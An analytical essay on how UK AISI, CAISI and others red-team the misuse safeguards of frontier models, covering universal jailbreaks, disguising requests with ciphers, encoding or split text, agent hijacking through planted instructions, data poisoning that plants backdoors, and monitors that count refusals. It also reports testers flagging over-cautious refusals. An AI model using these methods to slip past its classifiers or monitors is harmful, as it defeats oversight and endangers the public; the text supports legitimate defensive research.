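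Testers use policy documents to learn what the developer is trying to block. OpenAI shared its internal guidance on biological misuse. Anthropic shared the design of its safeguards, a record of known vulnerabilities, specific prohibited requests and the criteria for judging answers. With these, testers can concentrate on likely weak points and avoid reporting content that the company deliberately allows, whereas an attacker has to guess what is allowed. The documents also tie the test to the developer's view of what is dangerous. For ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites and run code for its user, both institutes attacked the safeguards with biological queries that OpenAI had supplied. A test based on those queries can't reveal whether OpenAI left out something important.

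Anthropic also let testers see its classifiers' scores. Suppose a classifier blocks everything that scores above 0.5. An attacker who can't see the scores and rewords a prompt, lowering its score from 0.98 to 0.55, gets the same refusal and may abandon a promising idea. A tester who can see the scores knows to continue. This makes the search much faster, so the time a government team needs is a poor estimate of how long an outsider would take.

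OpenAI's equivalent was to give testers access to its monitor's reasoning, which, like the scores, is hidden from ordinary users. The second tier of its monitoring system is a reasoning model that writes out a chain of thought before deciding whether content breaks the rules. If the model lets a harmful answer through, its chain of thought may show why the attack worked, whereas a score shows only how close the attack came.

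OpenAI turned off account bans for UK AISI and disabled some of its other protections during parts of the testing. Otherwise the testers would have kept losing their accounts. But bans are one of the company's main defences against persistent attackers, so the testers avoided an obstacle that a real attacker would face.

OpenAI tested its bans separately by sending two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process. Every red-teamer active in that period entered a queue for high-risk accounts, and staff reviewed and banned them all. This shows that the process can catch people who attack the system intensively, but it is weaker evidence that the process would catch someone who spreads the work over several accounts. For this reason, AI Lab Watch doubted that bans would be effective in *ChatGPT Agent*, its critical commentary on the launch.

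If skilled testers fail even with extra access, most outsiders would probably fail too. If the testers succeed, the flaw is real, but an outsider might need far longer to find it.

### Four months of attacks and repairs at OpenAI

UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent on 17 July and GPT-5 on 7 August. Its team included specialists in attacking AI systems and specialists in biosecurity. The team looked for universal jailbreaks.

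The testers attacked a prototype over several rounds, and OpenAI strengthened it between them. The two teams met about once a week, and the testers could discuss particular flaws directly with OpenAI's technical staff. OpenAI also built special configurations for later rounds based on what the testers had found in earlier ones.

By the launch of ChatGPT Agent, four rounds of testing had produced seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI patched all seven. At that point it still planned to give UK AISI the updated system for further testing, so there were no public results yet from new attacks on the repaired version. AI Lab Watch pointed out that once a company has fixed every flaw its testers found, outsiders can't tell how hard the next one would be to find.

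Three weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that UK AISI had found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's refusal training without making its answers worse. In most cases the generation monitor, which checks the model's output, flagged the content. One jailbreak evaded every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI was still patching it when the model was released. The company argued that anyone developing this jailbreak on the public system would have triggered many flags and eventually been banned. The CEPA article's claim that OpenAI fixed all the weaknesses before release is therefore too generous.

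UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports during the campaign. Some led to engineering changes in the product, others to corrections to how OpenAI's systems enforced its policies, and others to extra training for its classifiers. A developer has to work out which kind of repair each flaw needs. For example, UK AISI found configuration flaws that let malicious content enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. Retraining a classifier would not have helped, because the classifier never received that content, so OpenAI changed the product's configuration.

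The company also kept a set of UK AISI's universal jailbreaks and used it to measure changes to the monitoring system. Testing against such a set can show whether an update has reopened an old vulnerability, but testers still have to look for new ones.

According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the full moderation system had become substantially stronger by the end of the campaign. Finding a universal attack that evaded it now took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. This is meaningful evidence because UK AISI had attacked both the early and late versions. But OpenAI didn't publish how much time each jailbreak took or how many flags it set off at the start and end of the campaign, so readers can't judge the size of the improvement.

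Flags build up while someone is developing a jailbreak, when most attempts fail, so a person who receives a finished jailbreak might trigger very few. Bans make jailbreaks harder to discover, but the model's developer also has to find and fix those already circulating. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI set up a rapid response team that looked for them on social media, in bug bounty reports and in its own traffic.

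### Patches and a redesign at Anthropic

Anthropic's work with the two institutes began as consultation and grew into regular access to its systems. The testers attacked successive versions of Constitutional Classifiers on models that included Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found flaws both before and after release. At critical times they were in daily contact with the company. Anthropic described five classes of finding, without separating the British work from the American:

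| Class of failure | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions and false statements misled the classifiers | Patched the flaws |
| A universal jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges in a form the classifiers did not detect | Restructured the safeguards |
| Ciphers and substituted characters disguised harmful requests | Improved detection of disguised content |
| Harmful text looked harmless when split up within a larger context | Made targeted changes to the filters |
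| An automated system refined a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one | Was still using the result to improve the safeguards in September 2025 |

A patch makes sense when a classifier makes a specific mistake, such as accepting a false statement in the text it checks, because the developer can train it to ignore statements of that kind. With the encoded jailbreak, Anthropic concluded that blocking one encoding would leave the system open to others that worked the same way, so it changed the architecture to address the whole class of attacks.

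CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributed the redesign to the severity of the jailbreak. Anthropic's own explanation is more useful to other developers, because they can't judge from a flaw's severity whether it has a simple fix or is a symptom of a weakness that no patch will remove.

Anthropic's post didn't describe the new architecture, but the exchange classifier the company presented in January 2026 illustrates the general idea. Anthropic could have trained the older output classifier on each new disguise as testers found it. Instead, it let the classifier see the question as well as the answer, which addressed the reason many different disguises worked.

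A redesign takes longer than a patch and makes some earlier evidence out of date. Hundreds of hours of attacks on the old architecture reveal little about mistakes that only the new one makes, so testers need to attack the new version. Anthropic says it continued to give both institutes its latest systems.

The institutes also asked Anthropic what evidence would support its assumptions about attackers, how it would monitor a model after release and how fast it could respond to a problem. Anthropic says these questions showed where its threat models might need more evidence, which attacking the classifiers alone would not have done.

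### CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent

In the tests described so far, the user was the attacker. In July 2025, CAISI tested whether an outsider could take over ChatGPT Agent while it was working for an innocent user. This was a test of product security more than of misuse safeguards, but it followed the same steps of access, attack and repair, and some of the defences CAISI had to beat were AI systems.

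CAISI had early access to the product, which helped its team learn how the parts fitted together, and later attacked the released version. The team found two previously unknown software vulnerabilities. At first they thought that neither was of any use to an attacker, because other security measures in the product stood in the way. (CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's engineers made this initial judgement, but OpenAI's own account says that it was CAISI.)

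The team then combined the two software flaws with agent hijacking. As CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains, an AI agent usually receives its instructions and the material it needs for a task, such as emails or web pages, as a single input. An attacker can place instructions in that material, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user.

The combined attack got past several AI-based protections and succeeded about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it would have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems that the agent could reach during that session and impersonate the user on other websites they had logged in to. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

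Finding the attack took skill in both software security and machine learning. A software specialist might have found the two flaws, seen that the product's design blocked them, and dismissed them as harmless, while a machine-learning specialist might have hijacked the agent without knowing about the flaws that would make the hijacking damaging. CAISI's team had both kinds of expertise and used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the vulnerabilities.

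A 50% attack success rate may understate the risk, because an attacker can often try again or target many users. In an earlier experiment on a different agent, CAISI attempted five hijacking tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% after 25 attempts.

OpenAI had tested ChatGPT Agent against planted instructions before launch. On synthetic web pages in the text browser, the model ignored them 99.5% of the time. In harder tests, where attackers tried to make it fetch sensitive information, it resisted only 67% of the time. These tests measured the model's behaviour on prepared cases, without the product's other defences. CAISI studied how the product worked and then designed an attack on the whole of it, so it could find a route that no prepared case covered.

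The repair was quick partly because ordinary software flaws are often easy to locate and correct. Agent hijacking is harder to remove. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model. OpenAI's fix stopped the attack CAISI had found, but there is little reason to think it ended hijacking in general.

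### Testing one layer or the whole product

Testing one layer at a time shows which layers provide the protection, as SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra did. The research organisation FAR.AI spent 40 hours over two weeks attacking ChatGPT Agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which let an attacker past some of the layers but not all. It concluded that the product depended heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, and that this monitoring could be a single point of failure.

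Results for a single layer can also make a product look much weaker than it is. Before GPT-5's release, participants on a platform run by Gray Swan, a company that organises red-teaming contests, made 28,367 attempts to get help related to biological weapons from the model. They submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports. OpenAI sorted these into six groups and reviewed 10 examples from each. Its generation monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and the other two were grading errors. The reports showed weaknesses in the model's refusals, but OpenAI found no case in its sample where harmful content would have got past the whole system.

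Testing the whole product catches faults in the connections between layers, such as the configuration flaws that UK AISI found at OpenAI. A classifier could pass every test run on it alone and still never receive some of the text it should check. Testers can find and understand weaknesses by testing one layer at a time, but they need to finish by testing the configuration that customers will use.

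### Testing for one launch or continuously

A test tied to a launch gives the developer results when a decision is due. Continuous work gives testers time to learn how a system behaves and lets them apply that knowledge to later products. For example, some of UK AISI's attacks on o3 also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent.

The GPT-5 results suggest that the extra time matters. FAR.AI attacked the model through OpenAI's API for 80 hours in one week. It found a possible way past the monitoring system, but the attack made the answers substantially worse. It found no jailbreak that evaded every layer and still produced good answers. UK AISI, which had been studying the safeguards since May, found a jailbreak that evaded every layer. The two teams also differed in skills and access, which may explain some of the difference in results.

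Continuous testing also guards against relying on old results. Because GPT-5 used the same monitors as ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI republished its earlier monitor test results instead of rerunning the tests. But the monitors were now checking the answers of a new model, which might phrase harmful content differently. UK AISI's attacks on GPT-5 tested the monitors and the new model together.

Long collaborations have drawbacks too. Testers who know a system well may keep returning to the weaknesses they understand best, and a team that works with a company every week may find it harder to criticise that company in public. Anthropic combines expert testing with public bug bounties. In its view, the bounties produce many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding complex flaws that take deep technical knowledge.

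Continuous testing is becoming more common. In May 2026, UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing. OpenAI's private red-teaming contractors often return for successive launches, so they do not have to learn the company's rules and safeguards from scratch each time.

### Fixes that stop only the known attack

Developers can easily fit a repair too closely to the reported attack. CAISI and UK AISI demonstrated this problem with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. It resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of these worked only 11% of the time. The testers then designed new attacks for the upgraded model. They developed the attacks on one set of tasks and measured them on another, so that an attack couldn't score well just by suiting the tasks used to create it. The best new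 attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in three other simulated settings they weren't designed for.

A developer learns very little from rerunning a reported jailbreak and seeing it fail. The original testers, or others with similar skills, need a chance to change the attack and try again.

OpenAI's experience with cyber safeguards shows how large the difference can be. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's own automated search succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks before further repairs and on none afterwards. UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing, often within hours, and they seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one before launch, but UK AISI expected more testing to uncover similar jailbreaks.

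The two campaigns differ too much to show that OpenAI's safeguards had become weaker since 2025. The earlier one concerned biology, where the company could block most detailed laboratory help. The later one concerned cybersecurity, where it wanted to allow a good deal of defensive work, which may be harder to separate from attacks. UK AISI also had live access to the labels that OpenAI's classifiers assigned, which would have made its search faster. Still, a series of similar jailbreaks suggests that the repairs addressed individual attacks more than their common cause.

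OpenAI also made broader changes. GPT-5.6's larger versions had new classifiers that read the model's internal activity. For its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI put more work into training the model itself to resist jailbreaks. In September 2026 OpenAI reported, based on its own tests and on internal and external red-teaming, that Astra was significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, including during long tasks.

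### Too little time before launch

Even a good repair needs retesting, and there may not be time for that before launch. UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including those that required an agent to take many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the version it gave UK AISI to check had a configuration problem, so the testers couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked.

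OpenAI's other red-teaming campaigns offered some reassurance, since the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had confirmed. But UK AISI's jailbreak came from separate work, so this did not replace a retest by UK AISI. The two sides could probably have solved the configuration problem with more time. A campaign should plan for at least one round of attacks on the exact version the developer intends to release, with enough time afterwards to correct a failed test.

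Four private organisations received access to GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026, five weeks before its launch, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings in time. Testers can also retest a model whose safeguards are repaired after its release, as CAISI did when Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards.

### Testers without domain knowledge

Someone who is good at jailbreaking may not know whether the model's answer is dangerous. OpenAI hired 19 people with doctorates in biological fields to attack GPT-5 through its API. They spent about 380 hours over 10 days and reported 46 potential jailbreaks. Most of the reports contained some prohibited content, but OpenAI judged that only three had specific information of practical use for developing a biological weapon. OpenAI said the generation monitor would have blocked all three.

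Testers without that training might have counted every prohibited answer as a serious failure, and the developer could have spent its limited time before launch on the wrong repairs. They might also have dismissed a dangerous detail because it looked like routine laboratory advice.

Specialists don't always agree with the developer about what is harmful. Sixteen red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety tested ChatGPT Agent and made 179 submissions. Of these, 16 scored above OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI reviewed each one and either patched the flaw or decided that its policy allowed the content. In another 25 submissions, the testers reported that the system had been too cautious with a safe biological conversation.

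Testers also need to know how to attack a model, since a biologist may recognise a dangerous answer without knowing how to get one. For GPT-5, OpenAI chose about half of its 19 biologists for their experience of attacking its earlier models and the rest for their background in computational biology. They shared their discoveries in a group chat, which let them build on each other's attacks.

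## When inventing an attack is evaluation and when it is robustness research

Government testers often have to invent attacks. UK AISI kept looking for new universal jailbreaks as OpenAI repaired its safeguards, and CAISI helped design new hijacking attacks when the old ones mostly failed against an upgraded model. An attack designed against the specific defence being tested is called an adaptive attack. Inventing one takes time that an institute could use to test more models, and the result may interest people who will never use the model it was developed against. It is therefore unclear whether this work is evaluation or adversarial robustness research.

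### Why a test needs adaptive attacks

If a safeguard blocks every jailbreak in an existing collection, the testers have learned only that those jailbreaks fail. The developer may have trained the safeguard on the same collection, and a real attacker whose old jailbreaks stop working will try something else.

The mathematics of robustness makes the problem clearer. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write the worst case for an input x as

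δ*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x′)), over all x′ in C(x)

where f is the model, C(x) is the set of altered inputs that the attacker may use, and d measures how much the output changes. Nobody can try every possible input, so researchers estimate δ* from two sides. A successful attack gives a lower bound, because the worst case is at least as bad as what the attack achieved. A mathematical proof, known as a certificate, gives an upper bound. Certificates have been hard to extend even to large image datasets, and language models make the problem worse, so in practice someone testing a chatbot has only the lower bound. A weak attack gives a low figure whether the safeguard is strong or not. Testers can improve the measurement only by finding a stronger attack.

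Random testing is a poor substitute for a deliberate search for failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it.

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal, because the developer has to show that no attack works. No experiment can show that directly, so the best available evidence is that capable people who knew how the defence worked tried hard to break it and failed. They think running even the best existing attacks with their usual settings is worth very little, because earlier researchers tuned those attacks against earlier defences.

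They also limit what counts as breaking a defence. Its designers should state a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, because without one no experiment could contradict their claim. An attack outside the threat model may be important research, but it doesn't disprove that claim. In safeguard testing, the written requirement sets the same limit. An attack that stays within the requirement tests the developer's claim, while one that goes outside it may show that the developer was worrying about the wrong attacker.

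### The record on image classifiers

The case for adaptive attacks rests largely on a long series of defences that failed once someone attacked them properly. Most of the early ones protected image classifiers.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The standard attacks of the time followed the gradient, a calculation of how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient useless, by design or by accident. They included a step with no meaningful gradient, added randomness, or chained so many calculations together that the gradient vanished or exploded. Images that could fool the model still existed, but the standard attacks could not find them. Athalye and colleagues developed ways around all three problems.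 They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially, within the threat models their designers had chosen.

The other two defences used adversarial training, which trains the model on images made to fool it. With the better of the two, the model still classified 47% of attacked images correctly on a standard set of small photographs, compared with between 0% and 9% for four of the broken defences.

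Designers responded by testing their own work more carefully. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But when they attacked 13 recent defences, they got past every one and found much lower accuracy than the designers had claimed. Designers had often reused an adaptive attack made for another defence without adjusting it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only known techniques. In 12 of the 13 cases the designers agreed that the attacks worked, and in the other they did not reply.

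Calling a test adaptive doesn't make it a good one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needs its own analysis. That is less true now that AI systems can do some of the research. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI-run research produced new algorithms for attacking language models.

### The 2025 re-test of language-model defences

Researchers who moved on to language models often went back to the weak tests of earlier years. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, the technique behind agent hijacking. The designers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had usually tried a fixed list of old attacks or run a standard attack program without adapting it to the defence. The new attacks succeeded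 more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

| How the defence works | Defences attacked | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds or repeats instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Uses a separate model to detect attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
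| Runs a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every attempt for Data Sentinel; 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

The result for MetaSecAlign shows how misleading a fixed list of attacks can be. Its designers had reported that the ready-made attacks in a public benchmark succeeded 2% of the time. In the same setting, an adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time.

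Nasr and colleagues used three kinds of automated attack and held an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selection of the tasks, their automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the contestants together succeeded in all of them. This suggests that a test without human attackers will miss flaws, but it doesn't show that a typical contestant would beat the automated search, because the human figure pools the efforts of hundreds of people.

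These results don't transfer directly to the safeguards on frontier models. Most of the 12 defences came from published research, and most dealt with prompt injection, where the user is the victim. The attackers also had a great deal of computing power and, when attacking detectors, could see how confident the detector was about each attempt. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take. But a developer may be satisfied with a safeguard that makes attacks slow and expensive, and even Nasr and colleagues thought the detectors were worth having against unsophisticated attackers. The study does discredit the designers' use of near-zero scores on fixed lists of attacks as evidence of robustness.

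Nicholas Carlini is an author of the 2018, 2020 and 2025 attack papers, so they are not three independent confirmations. But the 2018 and 2020 teams released their attack code, so other researchers can check much of the work. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) also reports breaking all eight defences it covers.

Some designers now attack their own defences before publishing them. *RATION* (2026) optimised attacks against its own defence for AI agents, then replayed them against rival defences. The paper acknowledges that this may have made the rivals look stronger than they were, since nobody had adapted the attacks to them. *APEX* (2026) made a fairer comparison by optimising a separate attack against each defence.

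### What makes an attack research

Besides showing that seven defences were weak, Athalye and colleagues identified the flaw they shared and published warning signs that any designer could look for, including in new defences. For example, an attack with no limit on how much it can change an image should always succeed, because it could replace the image with another one. If it sometimes fails, the attack is faulty, and its failures are not evidence that the model is robust.

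Such work has changed how people build and judge defences, though attack research has so far been better at exposing defences that fail than at producing ones that work. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) credits guidelines from Tramèr and colleagues with greatly reducing the number of poor defences that attract attention. It also lists adversarial training among the few methods that have kept any advantage under strong attacks. But according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training scales poorly to large models, makes them less accurate on ordinary inputs, and doesn't protect against kinds of attack that the training left out.

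Breaking a single defence can also count as research if the method is new enough. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether AI models can break published image defences on their own. It uses real defences partly because a model that succeeded would produce research-quality results.

The two categories therefore overlap, but three tests help to place a particular piece of work:

- What is the claim about? An evaluation makes a claim about one product, while research makes a claim about a class of defences or models.
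- Who uses the result? An evaluation is mainly for the product's developer and whoever decides on its release. Research is also useful to people working on other systems.
- Does the finding outlast the next patch?

### A pre-release finding

The universal jailbreak that UK AISI developed for GPT-5.5 in six hours counts as evaluation on all three tests. The claim was about one model's safeguards, OpenAI was the main user of the result, and it updated the safeguards to make the finding obsolete. The testers had to invent the jailbreak themselves, so inventing an attack doesn't by itself turn an evaluation into research.

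A finding of this kind can lead to research if someone works out why the attack succeeded. Anthropic did this after government testers got past its classifiers with an encoded jailbreak. The testers' report concerned a single product, but Anthropic's later paper on its classifiers described general classes of attack and a design that resists them better, which other developers could use.

### Boundary Point Jailbreaking

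UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from February 2026, presents an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks against two of the strongest deployed safeguards, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

On balance, this work is robustness research that includes an evaluation. UK AISI tested two named products and gave the results to their developers before publication, and both companies built defences against the method. But the central claim is about any safeguard that judges one interaction at a time. UK AISI said the method was not a "one-off, patchable attack" and presented the findings as relevant to anyone trying to secure an AI system. The companies' defences may stop the method in its published form, but other attacks could still exploit the general weakness.

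As an evaluation, UK AISI's attack showed that Anthropic's classifiers failed against a stronger attacker than Anthropic had mainly planned for. Anthropic designed them to resist less skilled attackers with less time and fewer attempts, whereas UK AISI spent months developing the method. A researcher at a leading company then took several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. The testers also used accounts exempt from bans. By the rule Carlini and colleagues proposed, an attack that needs this much skill doesn't disprove a claim about unskilled attackers. However, Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its own bug bounty.

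### The data-poisoning study

In October 2025 UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published a study of data poisoning that did not test any product's safeguards. Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data so that the model later misbehaves. The planted material can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an unrealistic amount of text.

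Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make each model produce gibberish when given the trigger. One hundred documents weren't enough, but with 250 the backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents were 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

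The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage when the team trained existing models further. In those experiments, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

This is robustness research on all three tests. The claim is about how language models learn, it concerns any developer that trains on text from the public web, and no software patch would make it out of date. It also falls outside safeguard red-teaming, because the attacker interferes with the model's training instead of prompting the finished model. It still matters to safeguard testers because a model with a backdoor behaves normally until the trigger appears, so it could pass their tests and later comply with harmful requests.

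UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* calls this the largest study of data poisoning to date, but the study's largest models were small compared with frontier models. Anthropic noted that its backdoors were simple and had low-stakes effects. In a further experiment, continued training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. The study also assumed that the attacker could get the documents into the training data. It therefore shows that poisoning may get easier relative to dataset size, but not that anyone could plant a dangerous backdoor in a current commercial model.

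### Monitoring across many interactions

Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues write in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that their method is hard to stop by examining interactions one at a time, but that developing a jailbreak with it sets off many flags. They recommend that defenders add batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions.

A rough calculation shows why this could work. Anthropic's newer classifiers refused about one request in 2,000 when the company tried them on ordinary traffic, so a typical user who sends 2,000 requests would get about one refusal. If another user gets 1,000 refusals from the same number of requests, the developer has good reason to investigate, even if no single request proves anything. The developer only has to count each user's refusals, so the classifier doesn't need to become more accurate. The developer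 would have to allow for the user's work, since a chemist may trigger many more refusals than average.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) calls defences of this kind "stateful". They record a user's past requests and the answers to them, and block the user once the accumulated evidence points to misuse. An attacker can try to avoid this by switching accounts, so a developer also needs to look for patterns that several accounts share.

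The evidence for stateful monitoring is encouraging but limited. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tested a monitor that kept information from earlier conversations. It detected misuse more often and sooner than an ordinary monitor, while refusing no more harmless conversations. The monitor worked much better with 10 times as much background traffic as attack traffic than with 100 times as much, and the ratio could be far higher on a popular service. The paper concludes that the approach "helps to catch but does not solve" cyber misuse spread over many conversations.

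What a monitor counts also matters. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) describes a monitor that scored the harmfulness of a conversation after every turn and raised an alarm if the scores kept adding up. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak, and the monitor caught only 306 of these, or 12%. It also raised an alarm in 15% of the conversations that did not end in a jailbreak. Conversations that set off the alarm were therefore slightly less likely to end in a jailbreak (37%) than conversations overall (42%). This is probably because each message in a role-play attack can look polite and harmless, so the monitor has little to add up.

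Counting blocked requests avoids that problem because it relies on the attacker's failed attempts. A finished jailbreak may set off few flags, so this monitoring is most useful for catching people who develop new attacks before they can share them.

### Whether attack research makes scientific progress

Finding more attacks doesn't necessarily lead to scientific progress. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that the shift to language models has made robustness harder to define, achieve and measure. Researchers studying image classifiers could agree on a limit, such as a small maximum change to each pixel, and count the mislabelled pictures. Even that simplified problem is largely unsolved after a decade.

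In the formula above, C(x) has no natural boundary for a jailbreak, because the attacker may type anything. The measure d is also unclear, because people disagree about which answers are harmful. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers, but the judge makes mistakes and attackers can fool it. A defence with an output filter similar to the judge can get an almost perfect score while missing the same harmful answers that the judge misses.

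Results are also hard to check. The best attacks often come from people, and nobody can rerun a person's ingenuity like a program. Companies update their closed models without announcing it, so a second team may unknowingly test a different system.

Schwinn and colleagues agree with much of this but are more hopeful about a remedy. They want researchers to choose smaller problems with measurable outcomes and to test one kind of harm at a time. They also favour open models and shared benchmarks, which would let other teams repeat the work.

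One could also reply that image researchers made progress on an artificial problem, whereas jailbreak researchers study what attackers do in practice. Rando and colleagues partly accept this view. They say that demonstrating a real vulnerability can be valuable even if nobody can define the harm precisely. They ask that each paper state whether it aims for real-world security or scientific understanding, so that readers can judge it by the right standard.

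UK AISI's testing offers some evidence of practical progress. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, although the institute still broke every system it tested. Rando and colleagues had anticipated this kind of evidence; they accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but see little improvement in the worst case. Whether the average or the worst case matters more depends on the developer's aim. A seven-hour delay is a real improvement if the developer can detect and ban an attacker within that time, but it offers no protection if nobody is watching and a single harmful answer would be a disaster.

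By these standards, Boundary Point Jailbreaking is stronger as security work than as science. Outsiders can't fully repeat the experiment because the developers have since changed the closed products it attacked and UK AISI withheld some details. But Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that, as far as they knew, no earlier automated attack had achieved the same result.

The poisoning study comes much closer to what the critics asked for. The researchers could detect gibberish with a standard statistical measure, so they didn't need anyone to judge harm. They trained their own models from scratch and ran further experiments on an openly available one. Javier Rando, the first author of the critique, was also one of the study's lead researchers, and Carlini worked on both. To get this precision, they mostly studied gibberish, which is less worrying than the behaviours a serious attacker would want.

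### Whether government institutes should do this work

Official descriptions of the institutes don't settle whether they should invent attacks. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* lists their three main purposes as evaluation, safety research and the exchange of information. CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network* points out that each country decides how its institute should work. In practice, UK AISI does both evaluation and research. Its Red Team tests named models and also produces general studies, such as one from November 2026 on how the choice of attack can make a test of monitors misleading.

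The best argument for government attack research is access. To develop Boundary Point Jailbreaking, UK AISI sent a large number of suspicious requests to two competing companies' products without losing its accounts. Those companies are unlikely to give each other that freedom, and few universities could negotiate it. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did collaborate on the attack study by Nasr and colleagues, but they mostly attacked published defences rather than one another's production safeguards.

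An outside institute, such as a government tester, did not build the defence and so is also less attached to it. Carlini and colleagues warn that people who have worked hard on a defence easily believe in it, and have to change their whole frame of mind to attack it properly.

The skills are largely the same too. The failures of the past decade suggest that a team that can run only known attacks will make weak safeguards look strong. UK AISI says it develops advanced attacks so that companies can prepare before criminals use similar ones, and Davies says attackers and defenders improve together. If the institute left the development of new attacks to others, its ordinary tests would probably become easier to pass.

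However, the institutes have few people to spare. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, put CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million. UK AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff, so it can much more easily justify spending months on one method. Transformer also noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This fits the view that attack research makes a team better at testing, but the difference in resources could explain it just as well.

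CAISI is part of NIST, an agency for standards and measurement, so one might also doubt whether research on attacks is part of its job. Research on attacks against safeguards fairly clearly is, because attacks give only a lower bound on how vulnerable a system is, so a better attack gives a better measurement. This argument doesn't cover data poisoning, which the agency could study without improving its safeguard tests. A broader argument is that the government needs expertise. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* argued for keeping CAISI's predecessor because it had outstanding technical staff, existing agreements with developers and no regulatory powers.

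Government research could also help attackers. A new method might reach them through publication, a leak or theft, and the institute would have created the danger it wanted to prevent. The risk is smaller if the method is hard to use, as Boundary Point Jailbreaking appears to be, or if someone else would soon have discovered it. Both are hard to judge in advance, especially now that AI systems can help reproduce difficult research.

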